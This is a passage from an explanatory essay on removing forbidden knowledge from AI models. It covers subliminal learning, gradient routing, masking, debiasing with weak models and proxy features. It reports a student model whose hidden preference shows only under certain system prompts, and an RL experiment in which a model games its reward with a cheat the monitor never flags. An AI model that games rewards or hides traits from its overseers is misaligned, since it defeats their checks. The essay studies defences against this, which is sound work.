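It depended on a cheap method of training called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A layer of a network stores many of its weights in a large table, W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns a correction made from two much smaller tables:

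W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r, which is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, limits how varied the correction can be. If W₀ had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 would need only 64,000.

The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and nearly gone at rank 512, where wolves appeared in 10.3 per cent of answers. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared for the animals they tested. They suggest that at some ranks the student can match the teacher's digits only through a change that also brings the preference, while with more freedom it can match the digits without the preference.

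The result also depended on the system prompt. The student that scored 50.4 per cent had the standard Qwen prompt in both training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9 per cent. A student trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 95.7 per cent of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.7 per cent under the Qwen prompt. An overseer who tested this student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had almost no preference for wolves.

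Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all, and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed no effect. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found subliminal learning in several OpenAI models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how it trains customers' versions.

There may be a defence that does not require understanding the data. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the positions where the student and the teacher would predict different tokens. A program can find these positions without any information about which preference the teacher is passing on. In ordinary training, however, a student learns most from the tokens it would not have predicted, so a developer who ignored them all would lose much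 of the benefit of the data.

It is also unclear how much this undermines a ban on a concept. The student already had the concept of a wolf before it was trained on the numbers, and the training changed only how often it mentioned wolves. Restoring a missing concept this way would presumably require a teacher that started from the same weights and later learned the concept. A developer who trains one filtered model from scratch has no such teacher. The risk is greater for a developer who makes many versions of one model and trains some of them on the output of others.

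### Whether a reasoning system would rediscover the concept

A broader objection to filtering is that a sufficiently capable system will rediscover whatever its developers left out. It can reason and keep learning after training, and a person would use the same abilities to recover a missing idea. Removing these abilities would make the system much less useful, and developers are working hard to add them.

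The objection combines two abilities that have different limits. Reasoning can bring out only what the available evidence implies. Suppose that F is the forbidden fact and e is everything the system has been allowed to see. By Bayes' rule,

odds of F after seeing e = odds of F before × P(e | F) / P(e | not F).

If e is equally likely whether or not F is true, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the system is. To make progress, the system must learn something new by experimenting, observing or asking someone.

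Elections are close to this limit. An excellent forecaster at the end of 1930 might have given Roosevelt, then governor of New York, a fair chance of becoming president, but could not have known that he would win. Historical models seem to be poor at anticipating later events. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. They measured surprise as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the text, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise in several historical models, whereas surprise stayed fairly level in a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B.

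This measure probably exaggerates the models' ignorance somewhat, since a description of the 1960s may contain unfamiliar names and words even if a model could have predicted the general event. Asking a model directly can also mislead, because a model can evidently contain traces of a subject and still answer as if it had none. According to the technology news site The Decoder, talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes the present as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Yet some details of that war had leaked into its training data.

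Computer programming is a better test of rediscovery, because much of it follows from logic and arithmetic that people understood long before 1931. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. They gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted how many problems it solved at least once. The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include computer code, but they improved slowly with scale.

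Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. This small change required some grasp of reversing an operation, but the examples in the prompt supplied most of the missing concept. Similarly, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could answer biology questions when the prompt included the relevant summary. Someone who wants to restore a missing subject may therefore need only a few good examples and a model with the right general skills.

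A model can keep those skills even when a very large part of the training data is left out. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model that had the same design and amount of training, but was trained on modern web pages. Talkie did worse on average, but about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Physics may offer a harder test. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, gives a reason to doubt it. The paper distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising result, from deduction, which draws out what known rules imply, and induction, which generalises from many cases. According to the paper, Einstein reached his new axioms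 by imagining physical experience in thought experiments, and no existing text contained the material he needed.

If that is right, a system that learns only from text may miss some concepts that it could in principle derive, but a system with a physics simulator or a laboratory might still find them. Making a discovery in one way also doesn't rule out making it in another.

The historical models are too weak to settle the question. On a set of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM scored 43.3 per cent and talkie 55.8 per cent, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4 per cent. If talkie failed to discover relativity, that would be weak evidence about a system that can do advanced research. Success would also be hard to interpret, because even a few leaked sentences about relativity in the training data could make a recollection look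 like a discovery. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model meant for experiments in scientific discovery, the standard GPT-1900 base model had seen some text from after 1900. Its developer used a separate, stricter base model for this version.

### What rediscovery costs

Even when the evidence implies a concept, a system may need a lot of data to learn it. In another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, models had to learn from single coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the difference with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so distinguishing 70 from 71 per cent would take nearly 14,000 flips. A system that cannot choose what to observe may therefore take a long time to discover a subject that has only faint effects on the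 permitted data. A system that can run its own experiments may need far fewer observations, because it can choose those that best distinguish the possibilities.

The objection is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a system can test its ideas by calculation. It is also strong for human psychology, since removing every hint about people would remove nearly all the training data. The basic concepts of biology also leave many traces in permitted science. But the effect of a particular mutation on a virus may depend on details that nobody can predict from general principles, so a system would have to find the published result or do the experiment. A ban on such facts protects most when the system has no laboratory and no way to search for the answer, but few developers of useful systems would accept those restrictions.

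Even a temporary ban may be worthwhile, since a developer can combine it with other safeguards and use the time to improve them. But to know how long the ban will last, the overseer has to detect when the system has rediscovered the concept. Researchers can easily test historical models for this because they know what happened next. Luo and colleagues took their list of later events from Wikipedia. An overseer in 1913 could have built the same model from the same books but could not have written the test, because those events had not yet happened.

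## Confining unlabelled examples to removable parameters

A model still trains on the forbidden passages that a filter fails to recognise, and what it learns from them is scattered among its weights, where nobody can find it to remove it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding in advance which weights should hold this knowledge.

In ordinary training, each example changes weights throughout the network. In gradient routing, developers multiply parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example. Weights whose part is multiplied by 1 change as usual, and those whose part is multiplied by 0 do not change. The network still uses all of its weights to make predictions.

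To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add new units to certain layers before training. In those layers, training on words from examples labelled as forbidden mainly updates the new units. After training, they delete these units and repair the damage with a little more training on permitted text.

They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, forbidding stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When every forbidden story had a label, filtering gave the most durable ignorance. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. This is surprising because the routed model had trained on every unlabelled forbidden story, and nothing had stopped those stories from changing the permanent weights.

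### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to an effect they call absorption. The labelled examples create units in the reserved part that are useful for the subject in general, so these units also help to predict unlabelled passages on it. Because the error on those passages is then already small, training puts little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, put this more strongly, arguing that a model has no pressure to store dangerous information a second time when it can always draw on the reserved part. A commenter thought this was probably the main crux.

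A deliberately crude calculation suggests that there is some pressure, but that it fades. Let one number, y, stand for everything there is to learn about the subject. The permanent part of the network supplies a, the reserved part supplies b, and the remaining error is y − a − b. Both parts start at zero. A labelled example increases only b, by a small fraction of the error. An unlabelled example increases a and b by that same fraction. If u is the share of forbidden examples that have no label, and the examples arrive in random order, then a grows u times as fast as b. Training stops changing them when a + b = y, which gives

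a = y × u / (1 + u).

If a fifth of the forbidden examples are unlabelled, a sixth of the knowledge remains after the developers delete the reserved part, and if half are unlabelled, a third remains. A filtered model would eventually learn all of y from the unlabelled examples, because it has no reserved part to learn some of it. The amount that remains also depends on the order of the examples. If the labelled examples all came first, b would reach y before a had learned anything.

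The calculation treats the subject as a single unit and assumes that the two parts learn at equal speed, which they would not do in a real network. But it shows why the reserved part must help predict unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that sends labelled forbidden text through one module and all other text through another. Deleting the forbidden module removed the subject only when every forbidden story was labelled. That module did not help predict the unlabelled stories, so the permanent module had to learn them by itself.

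### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and hidden units, which then process each token separately. The developers reserve a few of both in every layer and divide the training text into three groups:

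| Training text | While the model predicts | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forbidden | All weights take part | Only reserved weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights change |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Reserved weights count as zero | Only permanent weights change |

At the end of training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Training without these weights on the harmless group prepares the model for their removal.

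An overseer who understands the subject poorly can leave any doubtful text unlabelled, whereas filtering requires a decision to keep or discard each passage. The overseer must still be sure that some text is harmless and some is forbidden, but doesn't have to identify all of either kind.

The earlier method blocked error signals at the activations of a few layers. A network computes its gradient by passing these signals backwards from layer to layer, so blocking them in one layer also distorts the updates to others. The method also let forbidden examples update some permanent weights, including all those in the layers without blocks. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the whole gradient normally, then set the part for the permanent weights to zero.

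### Deleting Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues chose Spanish as the forbidden subject because it is trivial to recognise, which let them control exactly how many labels were missing. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations, about 1.2 billion tokens in total. They reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish.

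At first, all the Spanish stories had labels. A quarter of the English stories were in the harmless group and the rest were unlabelled. The researchers then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories, chosen at random, into the unlabelled group. For comparison, they trained filtered models on all the stories except those labelled as Spanish.

Filtering became much less effective once a few Spanish stories went unlabelled. Under Selective Gradient Masking, the model's error on Spanish fell far more slowly as the unlabelled share rose. At every share above zero, Selective Gradient Masking removed more Spanish than either filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing. It preserved English better than the earlier form, but not as well as filtering. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English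 was about as good as the filtered model's after 80 per cent of training.

Deleting weights can make a model seem to know less Spanish than it does, because it may give Spanish words extremely low probabilities that a simple correction would fix. The researchers therefore adjusted one number for each token in the vocabulary, using text in both languages, before making these comparisons.

They also measured how much the unlabelled stories had taught the permanent weights. They trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same error on Spanish as the masked model. Leakage is

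(Spanish tokens the ordinary model needed) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw).

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model saw about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. For a filtered model, leakage is 100 per cent by definition.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent until more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more, even though they had the same number of reserved heads and units and therefore a larger share of their weights in reserve. The trend with size is encouraging, but the range of sizes is only eightfold, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

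### What the gradients show

If absorption explains these results, unlabelled Spanish should mostly change the reserved weights even without masking. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained with perfect labels. They gave it new stories in both languages, without masking, and measured how strongly each story would change each set of weights. Their measure was the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights, |∇θ| / |θ|.

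Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mostly affected the permanent ones. The reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, but the permanent weights received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish. If only the size of the updates mattered, the permanent weights should have learned more from unlabelled Spanish than they did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, and leave the question for future work.

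The test therefore supports absorption but does not fully explain the low leakage. It also used a model whose reserved weights had already specialised using perfect labels, so it does not show how the separation develops when many labels are missing from the start.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Spanish is easy to separate from English, and the missing labels in that experiment were artificial. Shilov and colleagues next tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled each article only with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology.

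Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The researchers put a random tenth of the other articles into the harmless group and left the rest unlabelled. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

The next table shows the share of training compute that each method effectively wasted. A figure of 95 per cent means an unfiltered model could have reached the same error with 5 per cent of the compute.

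| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures for general knowledge because the saved compute was used to train those models on more general articles. Masking carried a penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues give as 5 per cent in this comparison and 6 per cent elsewhere. But it removed more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they replaced biology with military history and warfare.

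They then tested how much further training would restore the missing biology. One comparison was with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a finished model to corrupt the activations that forbidden text produces. They trained all the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had.

The RMU model needed only 13 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology, so the strictly filtered and masked models needed roughly two-thirds of that amount.

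Part of this resistance may have arisen because the masked model was slightly worse in general. To control for this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about as poor. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. But its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

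Even before the deletion, the masked model had learned much of biology poorly, in effect losing 85 per cent of its compute on the subject. The reserved part therefore did not hold a complete store of biology for the developers to cut out. When the researchers reserved more units and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the loss fell to 30 per cent before the deletion and was 88 per cent after it. That version would suit a developer who wanted to give the full model to trusted biologists and the reduced model to everyone else, but it removed less biology than either filter.

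All these figures measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous biology. Shilov and colleagues expect that a masked model, like a filtered one, could use forbidden knowledge supplied in the prompt.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. A developer can switch each subject on or off in one trained model instead of training a separate model on filtered data for every combination.

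Labelled text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in the main experiments it also updated the permanent weights about half the time. Blocking all of its updates to the permanent weights would have isolated the subject better but made the model worse at permitted subjects. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, and both methods removed more as the models grew.

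Those experiments used complete labels, so they did not test absorption. Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at 400 million parameters, where they removed half the labels and let unlabelled text update every module. With all its modules off, the GRAM model's error on the forbidden subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. A model trained on data filtered with the same labels matched the ordinary model at 85 per cent.

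GRAM clearly did better, but 60 per cent is still far from ignorance. Some of that 60 per cent is probably general skill with language, which helps with any subject and makes up more of what a small model learns. Roland and colleagues hypothesise that absorption explains the advantage over filtering, but they leave a direct test for later.

Another 2026 paper, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applies gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models that already contain the forbidden knowledge. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only the router and a chosen set of experts. General text updates the router and the other experts, with the chosen experts switched off. According to the paper, any hazardous knowledge in those other experts should decay from lack of use. The training rule sorts text into hazardous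 and general, with no third group for text that the overseer is unsure about.

None of this shows that the method works in the largest commercial models. Anthropic, which had researchers on the GRAM project, says it has not tested GRAM at that scale or applied it to any of its Claude models. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

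### Forbidden text unlike the labelled examples

Every version of gradient routing needs some correct labels, because otherwise the reserved part has nothing to specialise in. In the Spanish and GRAM experiments, the missing labels were a random selection, so an unlabelled Spanish story was much like a labelled one, with the same common words and grammar. A real overseer is more likely to miss a whole kind of forbidden text, such as a branch of the subject it has never heard of.

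In the crude calculation above, knowledge that appears only in unlabelled examples has u = 1, so half of it ends up in the permanent part. The real share might be larger, since the permanent part has many more weights to learn with. Absorption would reduce the share only to the extent that the reserved part had already learned something useful for the new kind of text.

Shilov and colleagues did not deliberately test this case, but Cloud and colleagues came closer by using very narrow labels. In one experiment, they labelled only the word "California" and confined what the model learned from predicting it to a single activation in each of several layers. The words most closely tied to that activation afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which had a label.

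In another, they labelled just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved part initially damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web pages as badly as its predictions of hazardous biology. After a short repair on web pages and some retraining on two hazardous passages, its error was 0.032 above the original level on web pages and 0.182 above it on hazardous biology. The increase on hazardous biology was still 0.171 when the researchers ignored the 20 labelled tokens, so the effect had spread to other words. But those other words constantly appear alongside the labelled ones, which makes them easy cases for absorption.

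*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a systematic blind spot. The test concerned forbidden behaviour rather than forbidden knowledge. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The systems could earn extra points by cheating, and a monitor detected only some kinds of cheating. In one simple task, a model got extra points for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor never flagged "indeed".

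When the researchers subtracted points for flagged answers, the model learned to cheat with "indeed". When they instead used the flags mainly to decide which weights to update, then deleted the removable part, both kinds of cheating usually disappeared. In the simple tasks, they still subtracted points for flagged answers in the minority of training samples that the model produced with the removable part switched off. Ward and colleagues warn that this method can fail if what the removable part learns from flagged cheating does not carry over to the unflagged kind.

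They also call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, they did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. A simpler explanation in some tasks was that the system already earned its points by a flagged method and so hardly ever tried the others. That effect would not help a developer who trains a model on a fixed collection of documents, because the collection contains the unfamiliar kind of forbidden text regardless of what the model has already learned.

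## Avoiding a feature that nobody has labelled

Gradient routing needs some correct labels. Sometimes a developer has none, because nobody recorded the feature the model should avoid or because nobody knows what that feature is. A feature here means any property of an input that a model can use, such as an applicant's address or the colour of a digit.

Ethnicity is a common example of a feature that people can name but often do not record. Many countries forbid lenders and employers from basing decisions on protected attributes such as ethnicity or religion. Deleting these attributes from the training data looks like an easy way to comply.

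### What remains after deleting the column

Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 past loan applications, 500 from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. The bank's staff approved 70 per cent of group A's applications and 40 per cent of group B's, and nothing else about the applicants affected these decisions. Four-fifths of group A live in the north of the city, and four-fifths of group B in the south. The bank deletes the ethnicity column, so the model can base its predictions only on the district.

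| District | Applications from A | Applications from B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 280 + 40 = 320 | 64% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 70 + 160 = 230 | 46% |

The model learns to give northern applicants a 64 per cent chance of approval and southern applicants 46 per cent. As a result, members of group A average 60.4 per cent and members of group B average 49.6 per cent. Deleting the column reduces the gap from 30 percentage points to about 11.

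The district is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the protected one. This is another case of entanglement, and it gets worse as the bank adds columns. Suppose three independent proxies each indicate the right group 80 per cent of the time. If all three indicate group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 per cent, so the three columns together contain most of the information the bank deleted.

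The bank cannot measure the remaining gap without knowing who belongs to which group. Its records show only the rates for the two districts, and these would be the same if both groups were spread evenly across the city, which would leave no gap.

Removing the proxy's influence also requires data on the attribute. The bank could delete the district as well, but somebody first has to find out that it is a proxy, and in a real bank the district might also help predict whether people repay loans. A more precise method is to put ethnicity back into the training data. The model can then learn that staff approved 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B in both districts, so the district itself made no difference. To score a new applicant, the bank can average the model's predictions for the two groups, which gives everyone 55 per cent.

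### Sensitive data in EU law

European Union law allows developers to use the attribute for this purpose. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, and the Act requires them to look for bias that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination.

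The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and inserted a broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

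The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's copy of *Article 4a* lists the kinds of data concerned, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. An organisation may process them only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

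In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies recommended keeping the test of strict necessity and clearly limiting the scope of the extension, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity from everyone. Article 4a already applies, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the preamble, the earlier date lets providers start looking for bias lawfully before they are required to.

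The law gives the overseer controlled access to a concept that the finished system is not supposed to use. The deletion rule protects applicants, but because of it, a bank whose customers change may have to collect the data again to find out whether the gap has returned.

### Using a weak model's mistakes

A bank can ask applicants for their ethnicity because it knows that ethnicity matters, but researchers who train language models often do not know which misleading patterns, called dataset biases, their data contain. They have tried using a weak model instead of defining these biases.

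Much of this work concerns natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first shows that the second is true, shows that it is false, or does neither. The standard dataset, MNLI, has 433,000 labelled examples in English. In many of them, the right answer correlates with a superficial cue. A second sentence that contains "not" or "never" is often false, and one that shares many words with the first is often true.

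Another dataset, HANS, tests whether a model relies on shared words. It has 30,000 sentence pairs with high word overlap, and in half of them the first sentence does not imply the second. In examples from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced".

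Earlier methods required someone to identify a bias and build a model that relied on it. Such a model is useful only if it has learned the pattern that the main model should avoid. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* reports that a model that read only the second sentence of each pair helped less on HANS than one designed by hand around word overlap, because it could not compare the two sentences and so never learned the overlap cue.

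Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, expected a very small model to find such patterns by itself. They trained TinyBERT (4 million parameters) on the same examples as their main model, BERT-base (110 million). To find out what TinyBERT had learned, they sorted 1,000 training examples that it had got wrong with high confidence. In 43 per cent, it had wrongly predicted a contradiction when the second sentence contained a negative word. In another 43 per cent, it had wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first when the two shared at least five words.

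Other researchers had already reported both patterns, so Sanh and colleagues knew what to look for. But they also noticed that the weak model often predicted a contradiction when the second sentence contained gloomy words such as "dull" or "boring". The weak model may therefore have learned other patterns that nobody has listed, and the method can discourage the main model from using them even if nobody ever identifies them.

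### The product of experts

A classifier gives every possible answer a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Sanh and colleagues added the two models' scores for each answer j:

eⱼ = wⱼ + mⱼ.

Here w is the weak model's score, m is the main model's, and e is the combined score. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which is why the method is called a product of experts. If p is the combined probability of the right answer, the loss, which is the error that training reduces, is −ln p. Training changes only the main model.

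Suppose there are two possible answers and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. The last column of this table shows how fast the loss falls as the main model raises its score for the right answer. This rate, 1 − p, determines how strongly training on the example changes the main model.

| Weak model's probability for the right answer | Combined probability | Loss | Push on the main model |
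|---|---|---|---|
| No weak model | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

The main model learns little from examples the weak model already gets right, and much more from examples the weak model gets confidently wrong.

This discourages the main model from using the same cue, as a slightly larger example shows. Suppose the second sentence follows in 90 of 100 training pairs with many shared words. The weak model has learned this, so it gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 every time. The 90 regular pairs push the main model towards "follows" with a total strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the ten exceptions push it the other way with a total strength of 10 × 0.9 = 9. These cancel out, so the main model gains nothing by relying on shared words. Without the weak model, the pushes would be 45 and 5, and the main model would quickly learn the cue. After training,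 the developers discard the weak model and use only the main one.

### Scores on MNLI and HANS

BERT is old and far weaker than current models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. They are percentages of correct answers, averaged over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, second sentence follows | HANS, second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, the weak model | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
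| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT-base, mixture of the two kinds of training | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

The weak model nearly always answered "follows" on HANS, which makes it a very good stand-in for this cue. Training the main model against it more than doubled the main model's score on the pairs where the cue misleads, but lowered its MNLI score by about 3 points.

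But the score on the other half of HANS fell by 17 points. Since the halves are equal in size, overall accuracy rose only from about 62 to about 69 per cent (guessing would score 50). Some of the improvement therefore came from answering "follows" less often, whether or not that was the right answer. The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points on the misleading pairs.

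*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) presents a similar method. Its weak model has the same design as the main one but trains on very few examples. After so little training, models answered artificially biased examples almost perfectly but still did badly on everything else. In Sanh and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 55.2 per cent on the misleading half of HANS with a weak model trained on 2,000 examples, so the two kinds of weakness gave similar results.

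### When the weak model learns the wrong things

These methods assume that the feature the main model should avoid is easier to learn than the one it should use, because the weak model must learn only the unwanted feature. They don't require a label for that feature, but nobody can check that it is easier to learn without some idea of what it is.

Sanh and colleagues showed that the weak model can be too good. They replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model that had learned much more of the real task. The main model then scored 97 per cent on the misleading half of HANS but only 3 per cent on the other half. It scored 28 per cent on MNLI, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. The product of experts had discouraged the main model from learning the task itself.

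A developer would notice that failure, because the score on permitted work drops sharply. But if the weak model misses an unwanted feature, no score on ordinary data reveals it. The researchers found the improvement on misleading pairs only because other people had already identified word overlap and written HANS to test for it.

The method also needs exceptions to the cue. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues added a marker to 20,000 training examples and chose how often it indicated the right answer. Product-of-experts training helped when the marker was right at least 60 per cent of the time, but became less effective as that share approached 100 per cent. At 90 per cent there are 2,000 exceptions, and at 99 per cent only 200. If there were none, training would not push the main model to use anything besides the marker.

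The assumption about difficulty is often backwards for the subjects that safety researchers want to forbid. Virology, for example, is harder to learn than the everyday English around it. A model with 4 million parameters would learn common words and simple grammar long before it learned how viruses spread, so training another model against it would discourage the permitted knowledge first. A weak network can still supply labels for a data filter, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but in that case somebody has already specified the subject.

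### Later tests of the weak-model methods

A model can stop relying on a cue and still have the concept. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a simple classifier could extract known biases from a model's internal representations. They found that the more strongly training pushed a model away from biased answers, the more information about the bias its representations contained. One possible reason is that a model has to detect a misleading cue to compensate for it. A bank that cares only about its decisions might accept this result, but it is a serious failure for a ban on a concept, because the model now represents the forbidden distinction more clearly than before.

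HANS also tests only full overlap, where every word of the second sentence appears in the first. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) confirmed that three debiasing methods improved results on the misleading half of HANS, then examined ordinary models at lower levels of overlap. With full overlap, BERT was right on 99.7 per cent of the pairs where the second sentence followed and 13.3 per cent of those where it did not. When only 20 to 40 per cent of the words overlapped, the figures were 64.5 and 95.1 per cent. BERT had therefore learned to answer "follows" when the sentences shared many words, and also to answer "does not follow" when they shared few, a second habit that testing on HANS alone would have missed.

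*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that ordinary training can also make the weak model overconfident, so that it marks unbiased examples as biased. The proposed fix adds binary classifiers between the weak model and the main one. This improved results on unfamiliar data, but the method still relies on the weak model for an initial signal of what to avoid.

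### Separating the factors without labels

Another approach would be to separate data into its underlying factors before deciding which one to forbid. For pictures of simple objects, these might be shape, size, colour and position. If a program could represent each factor with its own number without using any labels, an overseer could look through the numbers and delete the unwanted one. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

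*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that it is impossible in general to identify the independent factors behind a set of pictures from the pictures alone. The theorem applies whenever at least two independent factors vary continuously. There are then infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, while the new factors remain independent and have the same distribution as before. The old and new factors can generate the same pictures equally often, so the pictures cannot show which set is the real one.

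Take two factors, colour c and size s, which are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Define

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2.

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A program could describe every picture by u and v without any loss, and no statistic of the pictures would reveal a mistake. An overseer who wanted to remove colour could delete u, but this would also damage the information about size, and v would still correlate with colour at 0.71. The bell curve makes the example easy, but the theorem also covers other distributions.

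The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that helps. A method could exploit that structure if its designers built in a preference for certain kinds of solution, known as an inductive bias. The preference has to match how the data arose, though, and the overseer cannot confirm that it does from the unlabelled data alone.

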